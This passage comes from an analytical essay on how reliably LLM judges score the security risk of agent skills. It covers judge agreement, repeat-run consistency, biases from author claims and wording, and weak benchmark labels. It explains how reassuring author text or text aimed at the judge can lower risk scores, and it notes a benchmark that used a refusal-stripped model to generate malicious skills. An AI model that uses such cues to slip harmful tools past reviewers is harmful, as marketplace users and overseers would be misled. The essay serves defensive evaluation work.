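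The benchmark paper's risk bands support the same conclusion. The paper lists 10% of Qwen2.5-32B's skills as High, 85% as Medium and 10% as Low, which adds up to 105%. These figures could be counts out of 120, in which case 95 skills are High or Medium.

A rate of 95% would also contradict the paper's main result. Of the 100 labelled skills, 78 are malicious, so a judge that flagged 95 skills would have flagged at least 17 of the 22 harmless ones, but Hossain and colleagues report no false alarms on those 22. They don't say which judge produced that result. It was probably Qwen2.5-32B, because the average levels they report for each category of skill, when combined over all 100 skills, are within 0.06 of that judge's average on every criterion.

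This is all inference, and it doesn't explain why a comparison on 100 skills would include 120 evaluations by one judge. If the inference is right, the range is about 35% to 79%, which is still very wide.

The benchmark paper has a row for "Llama-3.1-7B", a size that Meta never released. The name suggests the 8-billion version, but the numbers fit the 70-billion version better. The row's flag rate is 78%, compared with 79.2% for Llama-3.1-70B on the leaderboard. The mean CVSS score is 3.42 in the paper and 3.35 on the leaderboard, the mean SARS is 4.99 and 4.90, and the number of findings per skill is 4.17 and 4.09. The last three are averages, and each is about 2% lower on the leaderboard, which would happen if the same totals were divided by 101 evaluations instead of 99. Mixtral's leaderboard averages are all about 12% lower than its benchmark averages, which would fit 12 of 99 evaluations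 failing and being counted as zeros.

The size of the Llama model matters because Hossain and colleagues recommend judges with at least 7 billion parameters. If the "7B" model was actually the 70B one, they have no result from a judge of about that size. Size alone is also a poor guide to choosing a judge, since Mixtral-8x7B has about 47 billion parameters in total and flagged the fewest skills.

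The default judge, Qwen2.5-14B, is not part of this comparison. It flagged 30.5% of the 979 marketplace skills it scored. Hossain and colleagues take this as a sign that a smaller judge is more conservative, but the default judge may have flagged fewer skills because fewer of them were dangerous. If the 120 evaluations by Qwen2.5-32B were mostly of the labelled set, most of the skills that judge scored were malicious. Telling these explanations apart would require running both judges on the same skills.

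### From flag rates to kappa

Even without the results for individual skills, two flag rates limit how far the judges can agree. Suppose one judge flags 79 of 100 skills and another flags 35 of the same 100. They agree most if the first judge also flags every skill that the second one flags:

| | Second judge flags | Second judge doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge flags | 35 | 44 | 79 |
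| First judge doesn't flag | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The judges agree on 35 + 21 = 56 skills, so pₒ is 0.56. By chance they would agree on 0.79 × 0.35 + 0.21 × 0.65 = 0.413 of the skills. Kappa is therefore

(0.56 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413) ≈ 0.25.

This is the best case, because any skill that only the second judge flags would lower kappa further. With the published 95% instead of 79%, the highest possible kappa would be about 0.06.

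Although a difference in flag rates limits how often two judges can agree, similar rates do not show that they agree. Two judges that each flag 79 of 100 skills could agree on as few as 58 skills or as many as 100, and would agree on about 67 by chance. Neither SkillVetBench paper reports kappa for any pair of judges, but anyone can export the leaderboard's results and calculate it for the skills that two judges have both scored.

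All the judges in the SkillVetBench papers are open models from 2023 and 2024. Their disagreements are a reason for caution about the current leaderboard, but they don't show how much frontier models from late 2026 would disagree about the same skills.

### Running the same judge again

Most research on whether model judges agree with themselves comes from outside security. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. One task was to decide whether a summary was consistent with the article it summarised. Agreement between the three runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.33 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. The usual threshold for good agreement is 0.8. On a harder task, choosing the better of two chatbot conversations or calling a tie, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56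 respectively. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same answer in all three runs for only 61% of the conversations.

Judges can also be consistent on one criterion and erratic on another. When rating summaries from 1 to 5, the DeepSeek and Qwen models were fairly steady on coherence and factual consistency but much less so on fluency. It would therefore be better to measure reliability separately for each SARS criterion, because a judge might give the same level for irreversibility every time but different levels for blast radius.

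Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that newer and larger models are more consistent. Their results support the claim about newer models better than the one about larger models, since Qwen3-32B was more consistent than Llama-3.1-70B with less than half as many parameters. The Llama model is probably one of the judges in SkillVetBench, but its low consistency scores may not apply there, because the tasks and settings differ.

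Turning off random sampling would make the scores more consistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that it also made the judges slightly less accurate, and they describe a trade-off between consistency and performance. The evidence for a real loss is weak, because the accuracy of the three models fell by only 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points, which is no more than the typical variation between single runs. A better reason to keep sampling on is that turning it off, like using a low temperature, hides how close a decision was. Taking the majority answer of three ordinary runs improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

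*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each, and the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.748 for a single run and 0.937 for the average of five. The single-run figure is uncertain because there were only 20 solutions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 0.87.

The improvement follows from the Spearman–Brown formula. If one run has reliability r, the average of k runs has reliability

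kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.748 and k = 5, the formula gives 0.937. Gemini would need about three runs to reach 0.9. If the formula applied to Llama-3.1-70B's 0.33 on the summaries, that model would need nearly 20 runs. A marketplace could run a small pilot study and use the formula to decide how many runs to pay for.

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from run to run. If a judge always misreads "delete whatever the user approves" as deletion without approval, the average of fifty runs contains the same mistake. Repeated runs are still useful, because publishing their range would show which scores are close to a cut-off. "SARS 6.9, with runs from 5.9 to 7.8" is more informative than "Medium", especially to the author of a skill with such a score.

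### Different judges with the same written levels

Judges may apply the same rubric differently. Wang and Gao (2026), in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, gave five models the same descriptions of five risk levels and asked them to score 5,219 records of what agents had done. The models judged behaviour at run time rather than scoring tools before use, but some of them are much newer than those in SkillVetBench. Four of the five write out their reasons, while the fifth, JEV, returns only choices from a fixed list, with probabilities.

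A score of 3 or more out of 5 counted as a flag. Wang and Gao publish the counts of right and wrong decisions, from which one can calculate how often each judge flagged a record:

| Judge | R-Judge (53% harmful) | ATBench500 (50% harmful) | TraceSafe (50% harmful) | MCPHunt (22% harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 48% | 55% | 45% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46% | 35% | 29% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83% | 86% | 58% | 32% |
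| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40% | 14% | 11% | 4% |

On ATBench500, DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 86% of the records it scored and Qwen3-Next flagged 14%. They could have agreed on at most 32% of the records that both scored, less than the 50% expected from coin tosses. The gap between judges also varies by collection. JEV and GLM-5.2 flagged almost the same share of R-Judge, but JEV flagged more than three times as many records as GLM-5.2 in MCPHunt. A marketplace that finds similar flag rates from two judges on one collection can't assume the rates will be similar on another.

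Missing answers complicate these comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned a valid answer for only 59% of all records. In ATBench500, it did so for 54% of the harmless records but only 6% of the harmful ones, which partly explains its low flag rate there. Calculating kappa only from records with two valid answers leaves out most of the harmful ones. It would be better to report missing answers as a separate category.

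Wang and Gao didn't repeat any runs or calculate kappa, so some of the disagreement between judges may be random, though the randomness would have to be extreme to explain flag rates of 86% and 14%. The judges also differ in who hosts them and how they receive their instructions, and JEV's detailed instructions are different from the others'.

Judges can also agree about which items are worse while using the scale differently. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this using conversations in which chatbots responded to dangerous requests about chemistry and biology. Its main judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored how well each chatbot resisted pressure to help, from 0 to 100. On 90 of these conversations, four of five other judges produced rankings similar to GPT-4o-mini's, with rank correlations above 0.79, and the fifth reached 0.64. The correlations were only 0.42 to 0.58 for a second score,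 which measured how usable the dangerous advice was. Recognising a refusal seems to have been easier for the judges than estimating how much damage some advice could do.

A model can rank items much as people do and still give them different scores. Three experts scored 50 items of each type, and their ICCs with one another were 0.91 for resistance and 0.85 for usable advice. GPT-4o-mini ranked the items fairly similarly, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, but its ICC with the experts was only about 0.51 for both. Its scores were on average 23.8 points higher than theirs for resistance and 18.4 points higher for usable advice. Jin and colleagues therefore use it to rank chatbots, not to measure absolute risk.

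The same distinction applies to SARS. If one judge gives every skill a blast radius one level higher than another judge does, the two rank the skills identically, but every score differs by 0.74 points. A skill that the lower-scoring judge puts at 6.5 gets 7.2 from the other, which makes it High. This doesn't matter to a reviewer who works down the list from the top, but it does if the marketplace blocks everything above 7. Subtracting a fixed number of points may not correct the difference, because the gap can vary. For resistance, the gap between GPT-4o-mini and the experts was 17 points on the conversations that the judge called safe and 40 on those it called unsafe.

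### New versions of the same judge

A model upgrade can change a skill's score even when the skill hasn't changed. This may be why ClawHub's verdict on windows-control went from "benign" to "Review" without a new version of the skill. The skill's author can't easily tell whether the marketplace found a problem or only changed the model it uses for scoring.

Each row of SkillVetBench's leaderboard lists its judge, and Hossain and colleagues warn that scores are comparable only between rows with the same judge. Readers can use the listed name to spot a change of model only if the name changes too. The company that hosts a model can change it and keep the old name, so a marketplace needs to test its judge as well as record its name.

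A marketplace can check whether upgrading the judge model changes its scores by scoring a fixed set of skills before and after each upgrade. Suppose two runs of the old version put 6 of 100 skills in different severity bands, while the old and new versions differ on 15, of which 13 moved to a higher band. Randomness alone would probably account for about 6 changes, split fairly evenly between up and down. The additional changes, and their mostly upward direction, suggest that the new version is stricter. The marketplace could then review the 13 skills by hand, decide whether the new version is right, and either rescore everything or adjust its cut-offs.

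Models with closely related names can behave very differently. The counts that Wang and Gao publish imply that DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro disagreed on at least 36% of the R-Judge records that both scored. These models belong to the same generation and are not an old version and its replacement, but the result is still a good reason to test a new model before assuming it will score like related models.

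### How consistently people assign CVSS scores

It would be unfair to demand perfect consistency from a model if professionals don't achieve it either. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users, each of whom was meant to score four vulnerabilities. Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave a different severity rating.

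The 68% figure is the share of people who changed at least one rating, not the share of ratings that changed. If everyone scored four vulnerabilities both times and each rating had the same independent chance of changing, then about 25% of individual ratings moved to a different severity band.

People also disagree with each other. Wunder and colleagues cite a 2015 survey by Holm and Afridi in which 38% of the participants' severity ratings differed from those in the US National Vulnerability Database. In Wunder and colleagues' own survey, people disagreed about whether an attacker could exploit a vulnerability over a network, whether a user had to act first, and whether the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. They disagreed even about very common weaknesses such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run code in other people's browsers. All three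 questions were also in dispute for windows-control.

Wunder and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes more from CVSS itself than from how experienced its users are. Although 30% of participants had never read the CVSS documentation, reading it might not have helped much, since the specialists the researchers consulted beforehand also found some categories hard to tell apart. A better model might still score inconsistently if the rubric leaves two levels equally defensible, as SARS does for a mailbox password.

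These results don't show whether people or models score agent skills more consistently. The participants in the survey used CVSS 3.1, an older version than SkillVetBench uses, and nine months passed between their two attempts. In that time they could have forgotten or learned things that affected their scores, which doesn't happen when a model is rerun a minute later. The three experts in the study by Jin and colleagues agreed closely, so people can be consistent when they score a small set of items with a clear rubric.

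In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 85% of the participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. An inconsistent score can help a team decide what to look at first, although it is less suitable as the only basis for removing a skill from a marketplace. Running a model five times costs far less than asking five analysts, so a marketplace can check how stable a model's score is before acting on it.

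## Systematic biases in model-assigned scores

Averaging several runs reduces random variation but not bias, which recurs in every run. Suppose each score is the correct score plus a constant bias b plus random noise with variance σ². The average of k runs then has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/k.

If a judge gives skills a SARS that is one point too low, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, the expected squared error is 1.36 for one run and 1.04 for the average of nine runs. The bias contributes 1.00 of the error in both cases.

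*LLM Judges as Raters* measured systematic bias in 12 LLM judges that scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below. All 12 still had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant offset doesn't affect a correlation. No judge needed more than two runs to reach a reliability of 0.8, so further runs would have done almost nothing to reduce the bias, which was a larger problem than variation between runs.

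Unlike a constant offset, a bias that depends on how an author writes can also change the ranking.

### Claims about the code and its author

The closest evidence comes from models that look for vulnerabilities in ordinary code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether code was safe or vulnerable, changing only the sentences around the code. One pair of prompts attributed the code either to a principal security engineer formerly at Google's Project Zero or to a newly hired junior developer. Another pair stressed the benefit of clearing safe code quickly or the damage from a missed vulnerability. A third pair said an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE".

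The table shows how much recall on 435 vulnerable C and C++ samples rose, in percentage points, when the alarming sentence replaced the reassuring one:

| Model | Author | Consequences | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 36 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18 | 35 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 22 | 26 | 28 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 24 | 30 | −9 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4 | 21 | −9 |
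| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 20 | 4 |

Identical runs on a subset of the code differed by only about 3 points, so chance can't explain most of these shifts. GPT 5.2 flagged slightly more code when the expert had supposedly written it, which is the opposite of what one might expect.

The alarming sentences made the models more likely to flag both vulnerable and harmless code, but no better at telling the two apart. Across all the models and prompts, the false-positive rate rose by about one point for every point that recall rose. Some of the models' reasons for flagging code were also wrong. Attributing the code to the security engineer led GPT 5.2 to flag nine vulnerable samples that it had previously passed, but it identified the real flaw in only two of them.

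The marketplace's wording of the task also affects the scores. In another test by Shahriar and colleagues, asking for violations of secure coding guidelines raised recall by an average of 16 points compared with a neutral request, but false positives rose as well. SkillVetBench's prompt is like the first request, since it lists 15 categories of vulnerability and tells the judge to flag dangerous content. This may account for some of the unsupported findings about windows-control.

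Claims inside the code can also influence a judge. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether programs solved a programming task. Llama-3.1-70B accepted 16.5% of the wrong Python programs, but 41.9% when each program began with the comment "correct code". The same comment raised GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 36.9% to 49.0%. Comments that presented the author as an expert had a much smaller effect, raising GPT-4o's rate to 39.2%.

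Most of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to sway. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models. The benchmark had only 100 samples, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Liu and Gao gave models notes from another security tool, a code analyser, some true and some false. Notes that wrongly listed a safety check as present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points, compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes that wrongly listed a check as missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

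This seems to conflict with the table above, where the word "VULNERABLE" made most models flag more code, including harmless code. The likely explanation is that a note about a particular check gives the model something to look for, while a bare verdict doesn't. ClawScan gives its model the results of three other scanners, so it would probably do better to pass on specific findings than overall verdicts. It should also have its model verify reassuring results at least as carefully as alarming ones.

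Both studies used ordinary code, not agent skills. But Shahriar and colleagues found that the author's reputation had about twice as much effect on vulnerabilities that require reasoning (17 points) as on those with a recognisable pattern (9 points). Many of the dangers in a skill also require reasoning, since they depend on what an agent will do after reading the instructions.

### Length, polish and names

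A model judge may treat long or complicated material as evidence of care. Moon and colleagues tested this by adding unused functions to programs. Adding eight raised the share of incorrect Python programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted from 36.5% to 53%. Adding one had no consistent effect across models. The added functions increased both length and apparent complexity, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

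Variable names had a smaller effect. When Moon and colleagues replaced them with 24 random letters, accuracy changed by 4.3 points on average, and in 80% of cases the judges became more likely to call the code correct. Most human reviewers would probably trust such code less.

The evidence on polish is less direct. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had models choose the better of two pieces of code, with a short note added about each. When the notes described one candidate as having rich formatting and engaging trivia and the other as plain, a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between unit tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5%. The judge was reacting to a statement about formatting, not to the formatting itself. A choice between two candidates may also be easier to bias than a rating on a written scale.

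These results show that superficial features can change how a model judges code, but not whether they would raise or lower a security risk score. Random names and unused code can be signs that somebody is hiding something, so a model might reasonably assign a higher risk score. Long documentation might lower the score by looking professional, or raise it because there are more passages to flag.

### The order of levels and a judge's own writing

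A rubric lists its levels as options, and models can favour a level partly because of its place in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges on four datasets and found statistically significant preferences for particular positions, which differed between models. The order of the criteria mattered too. The effect may be too small to move a skill into another severity band, and its size for security rubrics is untested.

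The SARS rubric always lists its levels from 0 to 3 and its criteria from Instruction Fidelity Risk (IFR) to Chain Amplification (CA), so a judge biased towards the third option will give every skill too many 2s, and repeated runs won't reveal this. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric's wording and the order of the skill's segments can affect scores, but they don't measure either effect in their leaderboard paper.

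*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes varying the order of the levels, their symbols, and the score attached to an example answer. The last matters for any attempt to improve SARS by adding examples of scored skills. If every example had a 3 for irreversibility, the judge might give 3s too often.

A judge may also prefer its own text, or text in a similar style. Many skill authors presumably use language models to write their documentation, so a skill could get a milder score because its author and the marketplace use the same model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models score 300 selections, some their own and some from other models, three times each on a scale from 1 to 7. According to its title, the score is biased by the label alone, whether it attributes the selection to the judge or to another model. The experiment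 didn't involve code or security, so this bias is among the weaker reasons to distrust a tool's score.

### Middle levels and general impressions

Essay judges sometimes avoid the ends of the scale, as Gemma 3 did with the GRE essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points higher than people had, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. This tendency is difficult to measure because the essays with the highest human scores include some that people had overrated, which accounts for part of the gap. A check that avoided this problem used four sets of English essays with two human raters each. Scores bunched toward the middle in two sets, but not in the third, and the fourth showed the opposite pattern.

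SkillVetBench's published averages are consistent with bunching. The average IFR is 2.00 in five of the seven categories of malicious skills, and 2.11 and 2.19 in the other two. One of the five is prompt injection, which has 19 skills. The simplest explanation for its average is that the judge gave nearly all 19 a 2, although equal numbers of 1s and 3s would also average 2.00. The CA averages are also close together, between 1.80 and 2.19.

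Hossain and colleagues take the consistently high CA as confirmation that all the malicious skills contribute to attack chains, but the averages would look the same if the judge gave a 2 to anything suspicious. Publishing how often the judge used each level would show whether it distinguished between these skills at all. Levels assigned by experts would show whether the skills warranted different levels.

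General impressions could affect SARS more than bunching does. An impression that raises one criterion by a level adds at most 0.74 points to the score, but one that raises all five by a level adds 3.3. The read-only search skill that scored 3.7 in an earlier example would then score 7.0 and move from Low to High.

Whether models are more prone to this halo effect than people is unsettled, and the measurements come from essays. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based judging, argues that each added criterion creates more ways for criteria to interfere with one another. It also warns that a weighted sum can amplify a judge's errors when one criterion depends on another. SARS has this problem to some extent, since one misreading can raise IFR, Blast Radius (BR) and CA together.

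### When the author supplies the evidence

Researchers chose what information the judge received about the code in these experiments. In a marketplace, developers write the descriptions, comments and documentation for their own skills, and the judge uses that text as evidence of what the skills do.

Honest authors can benefit from this bias too. Someone who calls a skill "secure" in every heading might get lower risk levels than a more modest author with identical code. But authors who are hiding something harmful have more reason to sound reassuring, so the bias may lower the scores of harmful skills more than those of harmless ones. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that an author can also include text aimed at the judge.

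A marketplace can't solve this by deleting the prose before the judge sees it, because the agent will still read and follow it. The judge is also sometimes right to react to the prose. When Moon and colleagues added comments that misdescribed what a program did, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs fell by 22 to 27 points in the four main languages. Rejecting those programs is a mistake when judging whether they work, but in a security review, a description that doesn't match the code is a good reason for suspicion.

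### A controlled-change test

Evaluators can measure these biases by changing one feature of a tool or plugin that shouldn't affect its risk score, without changing its behaviour, and comparing the scores of the two versions. They must score each version several times with the same judge, prompt and settings.

Before starting, the scorer has to decide which criteria the feature should not affect. An author's identity may be evidence of intent, but it doesn't affect whether the user can undo a deletion. Someone also has to check that the behaviour is the same. This is easy for a changed author name and harder for a rewritten SKILL.md, because a small change in its instructions may change how an agent acts.

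The results should include the mean shift in each criterion and the share of artifacts that change severity band. Here are invented results for 100 skills, using the average of five runs for each version:

| Second version | IFR | DG | Irreversibility | BR | CA | Changed band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 5% |
| Well-known company as author | −0.20 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.15 | −0.18 | 14% |
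| Real permanent deletion added | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 22% |

The identical copies show how much change to expect from randomness alone. Naming a well-known company as the author lowers SARS by 0.43 points on average (1.15 / 2.7) and moves nearly three times as many skills into another band as the identical copies do. The shifts are largest for IFR, BR and CA, so those are the levels to investigate first. The added deletion checks that the judge still responds to a real change, because a judge that gave every skill a 2 on every criterion would otherwise appear unbiased.

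Measuring the share of scores that change band is necessary because a mean can hide shifts in opposite directions. Shahriar and colleagues found that the code author's reputation had almost no average effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the model flagged 12 vulnerable samples only when they were attributed to the junior developer and 15 only when they were attributed to the engineer. They interpret this as two opposing biases that cancel out. It could also be ordinary variation between runs, and comparing two runs of the same prompt would help distinguish the two explanations.

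GPT 5.2's changes were much more one-sided. It flagged 23 samples only with the engineer as author and 5 only with the junior developer. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests.

### How much countermeasures help

Hiding the author's name and the skill's popularity keeps the judge from using those cues. In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, recall for the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models was 7 to 17 points lower with the security engineer's name than with no author. Hiding the name would have restored that recall but also added false alarms, since the two rose together. Hiding names therefore treats authors equally but doesn't make the judge more accurate. Shahriar and colleagues didn't test download counts or stars.

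Hiding this information removes a legitimate warning sign when the account is new and has no history. A marketplace could withhold the information from the judge that assigns the levels and consider it in a separate step.

Telling the judge not to trust claims seems less dependable than checking the claims against the code. Liu and Gao tried several such instructions, and the best one raised accuracy by 18 points on their first set of code but failed on new code. They got better results by checking each claim in a separate call and then showing the judge which claims were false. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances and did not lower it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

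Scoring each criterion in its own call reduces halo. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, separate calls cut median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of six judges. This was an exploratory test on essays, and less halo doesn't guarantee better scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also compared separate calls with whole-rubric scoring, and the judges shared many of their errors in both setups.

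*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* proposes reducing position bias by scoring the same text several times, with the levels reordered so that each appears equally often in every position. For the four SARS levels, four rotations of the list would do this. Averaging the four scores should remove a simple preference for one position, but not errors in how the model interprets the levels. Shuffling the levels once for each skill requires only one scoring run per skill. This turns the bias into random variation, which averages out over many skills but can still distort any one score. The extent to which either method would improve security scores is untested.

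In the study by Moon and colleagues, asking the judge to work through test cases before deciding reduced the average shift caused by superficial changes from 8.4 to 4.1 points for wrong programs and from 5.2 to 4.2 for correct ones. But accuracy on unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

Hossain and colleagues recommend combining several judges to reduce the bias of any one model. This works only if the judges have different biases, because a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* looked at the cases where one judge, JEV, was most confident and wrong. The other judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, which would exaggerate the overlap.

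Calibration uses people's scores to correct a judge's general harshness or leniency. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, subtracting each judge's average error on 10 essays reduced its typical error on other essays from 191 points to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. At a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. A marketplace that corrected a harsh judge this way could therefore admit more harmful skills.

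## How well scores separate harmful tools from harmless ones

A score can be consistent and unaffected by the skill author's reputation but still fail to separate harmful skills from harmless ones. Testing this requires skills already known to be harmful or harmless. Hossain and colleagues tested SkillVetBench on 100 skills from ClawHub, 78 labelled malicious and 22 labelled benign. It flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the benign ones (100% recall and a false-positive rate of zero).

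A verdict of "suspicious" counted as a flag for every scanner in the comparison, so the comparison is fair in that respect. SkillVetBench rated 6 of the 78 skills malicious and the other 72 suspicious, mainly because it reserves "malicious" for skills that also misbehave in a test run. A marketplace that removed only skills rated malicious would therefore have kept 72 of the 78.

### Where the labels came from

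Hossain and colleagues call the 78 skills "confirmed-malicious", but according to their appendix on data collection, the labels came from ClawHub's built-in review system, which had sorted the skills into malicious, suspicious and benign. They don't describe experts checking these labels, and their test runs covered only 10 skills. They also don't explain how they reduced the three labels to two groups. The 78 probably include some skills that ClawHub labeled only suspicious.

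The labels are therefore not independent of the scanners under test. They may not be independent of the judge's method either, because ClawHub's reviewer also uses a language model. If that reviewer supplied the labels, a perfect result partly shows that two language models agree.

It is hard to tell which system supplied the labels. Hossain and colleagues write that public scanners had already flagged every malicious sample. But in their results, ClawScan flagged 29 of the 78 malicious samples and VirusTotal flagged 15, so at least 34 had no flag from either. They describe ClawScan as a pattern-matching engine, so they may have tested an older version than the one that produced the labels. A dated record of each label would have settled this.

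Some of the 78 also seem to be exploitable rather than malicious. One skill in the case studies, xiaohongshu_mcp, searches and posts on a Chinese social network. Hossain and colleagues object that it puts the user's search terms into requests without checking them and that the text later reaches the agent's memory. An attacker could use this weakness, but it isn't evidence that the author meant harm. The judge's list of "dangerous patterns" even includes a note that openpyxl, a Python library for spreadsheets, "preserves formulas but does not calculate them".

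The 22 benign skills are probably too easy to tell from the malicious ones. Hossain and colleagues define them as skills with none of the warning signs of their seven attack categories. Those signs include requests to outside websites, shell pipes and installing packages with pip, all of which are common in legitimate software. The benign skills have an average CVSS score of 0.00, whereas 536 of the 1,299 evaluations on the public leaderboard gave a score above zero. The legitimate version of tidy-mailbox, which deletes email with the user's approval, would have been a harder and more useful test. Hossain and colleagues point out that a genuine desktop-automation tool has much in common with a malicious one.

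### The comparison with other scanners

The leaderboard paper compares SkillVetBench with eight other methods on what it presents as overall recall. Those figures are actually for command injection, which accounts for only 27 of the 78 malicious skills. The totals below come from adding up the verdicts in the benchmark paper:

| Method | "Overall" recall in the leaderboard paper | Command injection | All categories with results |
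|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 33% | 9 of 27 | 15 of 78 (19%) |
| ClawScan | 48% | 13 of 27 | 29 of 78 (37%) |
| CodeBERT | 70% | 19 of 27 | 31 of 69 (45%) |
| Language model, no examples | 74% | 20 of 27 | 46 of 69 (67%) |
| SkillSieve | 85% | 23 of 27 | 56 of 69 (81%) |
| SkillVetBench | 100% | 27 of 27 | 78 of 78 (100%) |

The mistake makes the other methods look better than they are, so correcting it increases SkillVetBench's lead. That lead is largest for prompt injection, where VirusTotal flagged none of the 19 skills and ClawScan flagged 3.

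Three of the totals are out of 69 because the benchmark paper gives no results for those methods on the nine memory-poisoning skills, though the leaderboard paper reports that CodeBERT detected none of the nine. ClawScan's total is uncertain because one table in the benchmark paper shows it catching four of the five data-exposure skills and another shows it catching one.

SkillVetBench's own figures conflict too. The leaderboard paper gives its precision as 0.96, but a scanner with no false alarms has a precision of exactly 1. The likeliest source of 0.96 is 27 / 28, meaning 27 correct flags for command injection and one false alarm. The benchmark paper's F1 values support this. F1 combines precision and recall:

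F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of harmful skills flagged, FP the number of harmless skills flagged, and FN the number of harmful skills missed. The paper reports an F1 of 0.91 for the five data-exposure skills, all of which were caught. That score is 10/11, which requires one false alarm. The F1 values reported for five other attack categories also each fit exactly one false alarm. Either SkillVetBench flagged one of the 22 harmless skills, or someone added a false alarm to the calculation by mistake.

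The comparison with a plain language model doesn't show whether a detailed rubric improves detection, because SkillVetBench's gain could also come from the choice of model or the way the labels were made. Hossain and colleagues cite GPT-4 for the plain model, while SkillVetBench ran on open models. Without examples, the plain model caught 46 of 69 malicious skills and flagged 3 of the 22 benign ones. With a few examples, it caught 52 and flagged 2.

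### What 22 harmless skills can show

Even with perfect labels, 22 skills are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless skills would have about a one-in-three chance of flagging none of the 22.

Hossain and colleagues address this with Wilson intervals, which give a range of true rates compatible with a result. When a scanner gets all n cases right, the lower end of the 95% interval is

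n / (n + 3.84).

With 78 malicious skills in the test, the scanner's true miss rate could be nearly 5%. With 22 benign skills, its true false-positive rate could be nearly 15%, or up to about 22% if the scanner did raise one false alarm.

A rate of 15% would make the flags almost useless in a marketplace where malware is rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 skills are malicious and the judge catches all 50. At the upper limit of 14.9%, it also flags about 1,480 of the 9,950 harmless skills, and only 50 of its 1,530 flags are correct:

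| True false-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 14.9% | 1,480 | 3% |
| 1% | 100 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 83% |

The first row is a worst case that the test can't rule out, and SkillVetBench's real false-alarm rate may be much lower. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 380 harmless skills with no false alarms, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,840. These skills would also have to resemble the ones in the marketplace, because even a large sample of easy cases wouldn't measure the false-alarm rate on marketplace skills.

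### A larger test with known attacks

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from public sources, 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners, and 3,214 were generated for the benchmark.

A model with its refusals removed wrote malicious skills for 108 combinations of attack route, harmful behaviour and hiding place. It imitated real malicious Python packages or known attack prompts and used popular harmless skills as a disguise. Each skill then had to show its harmful behaviour when an agent used it in an isolated environment. Most code attacks left hard evidence, such as a connection to the attacker's address, but most prompt injections did not, so their labels depend on GPT-5.4-mini's reading of the agent's output.

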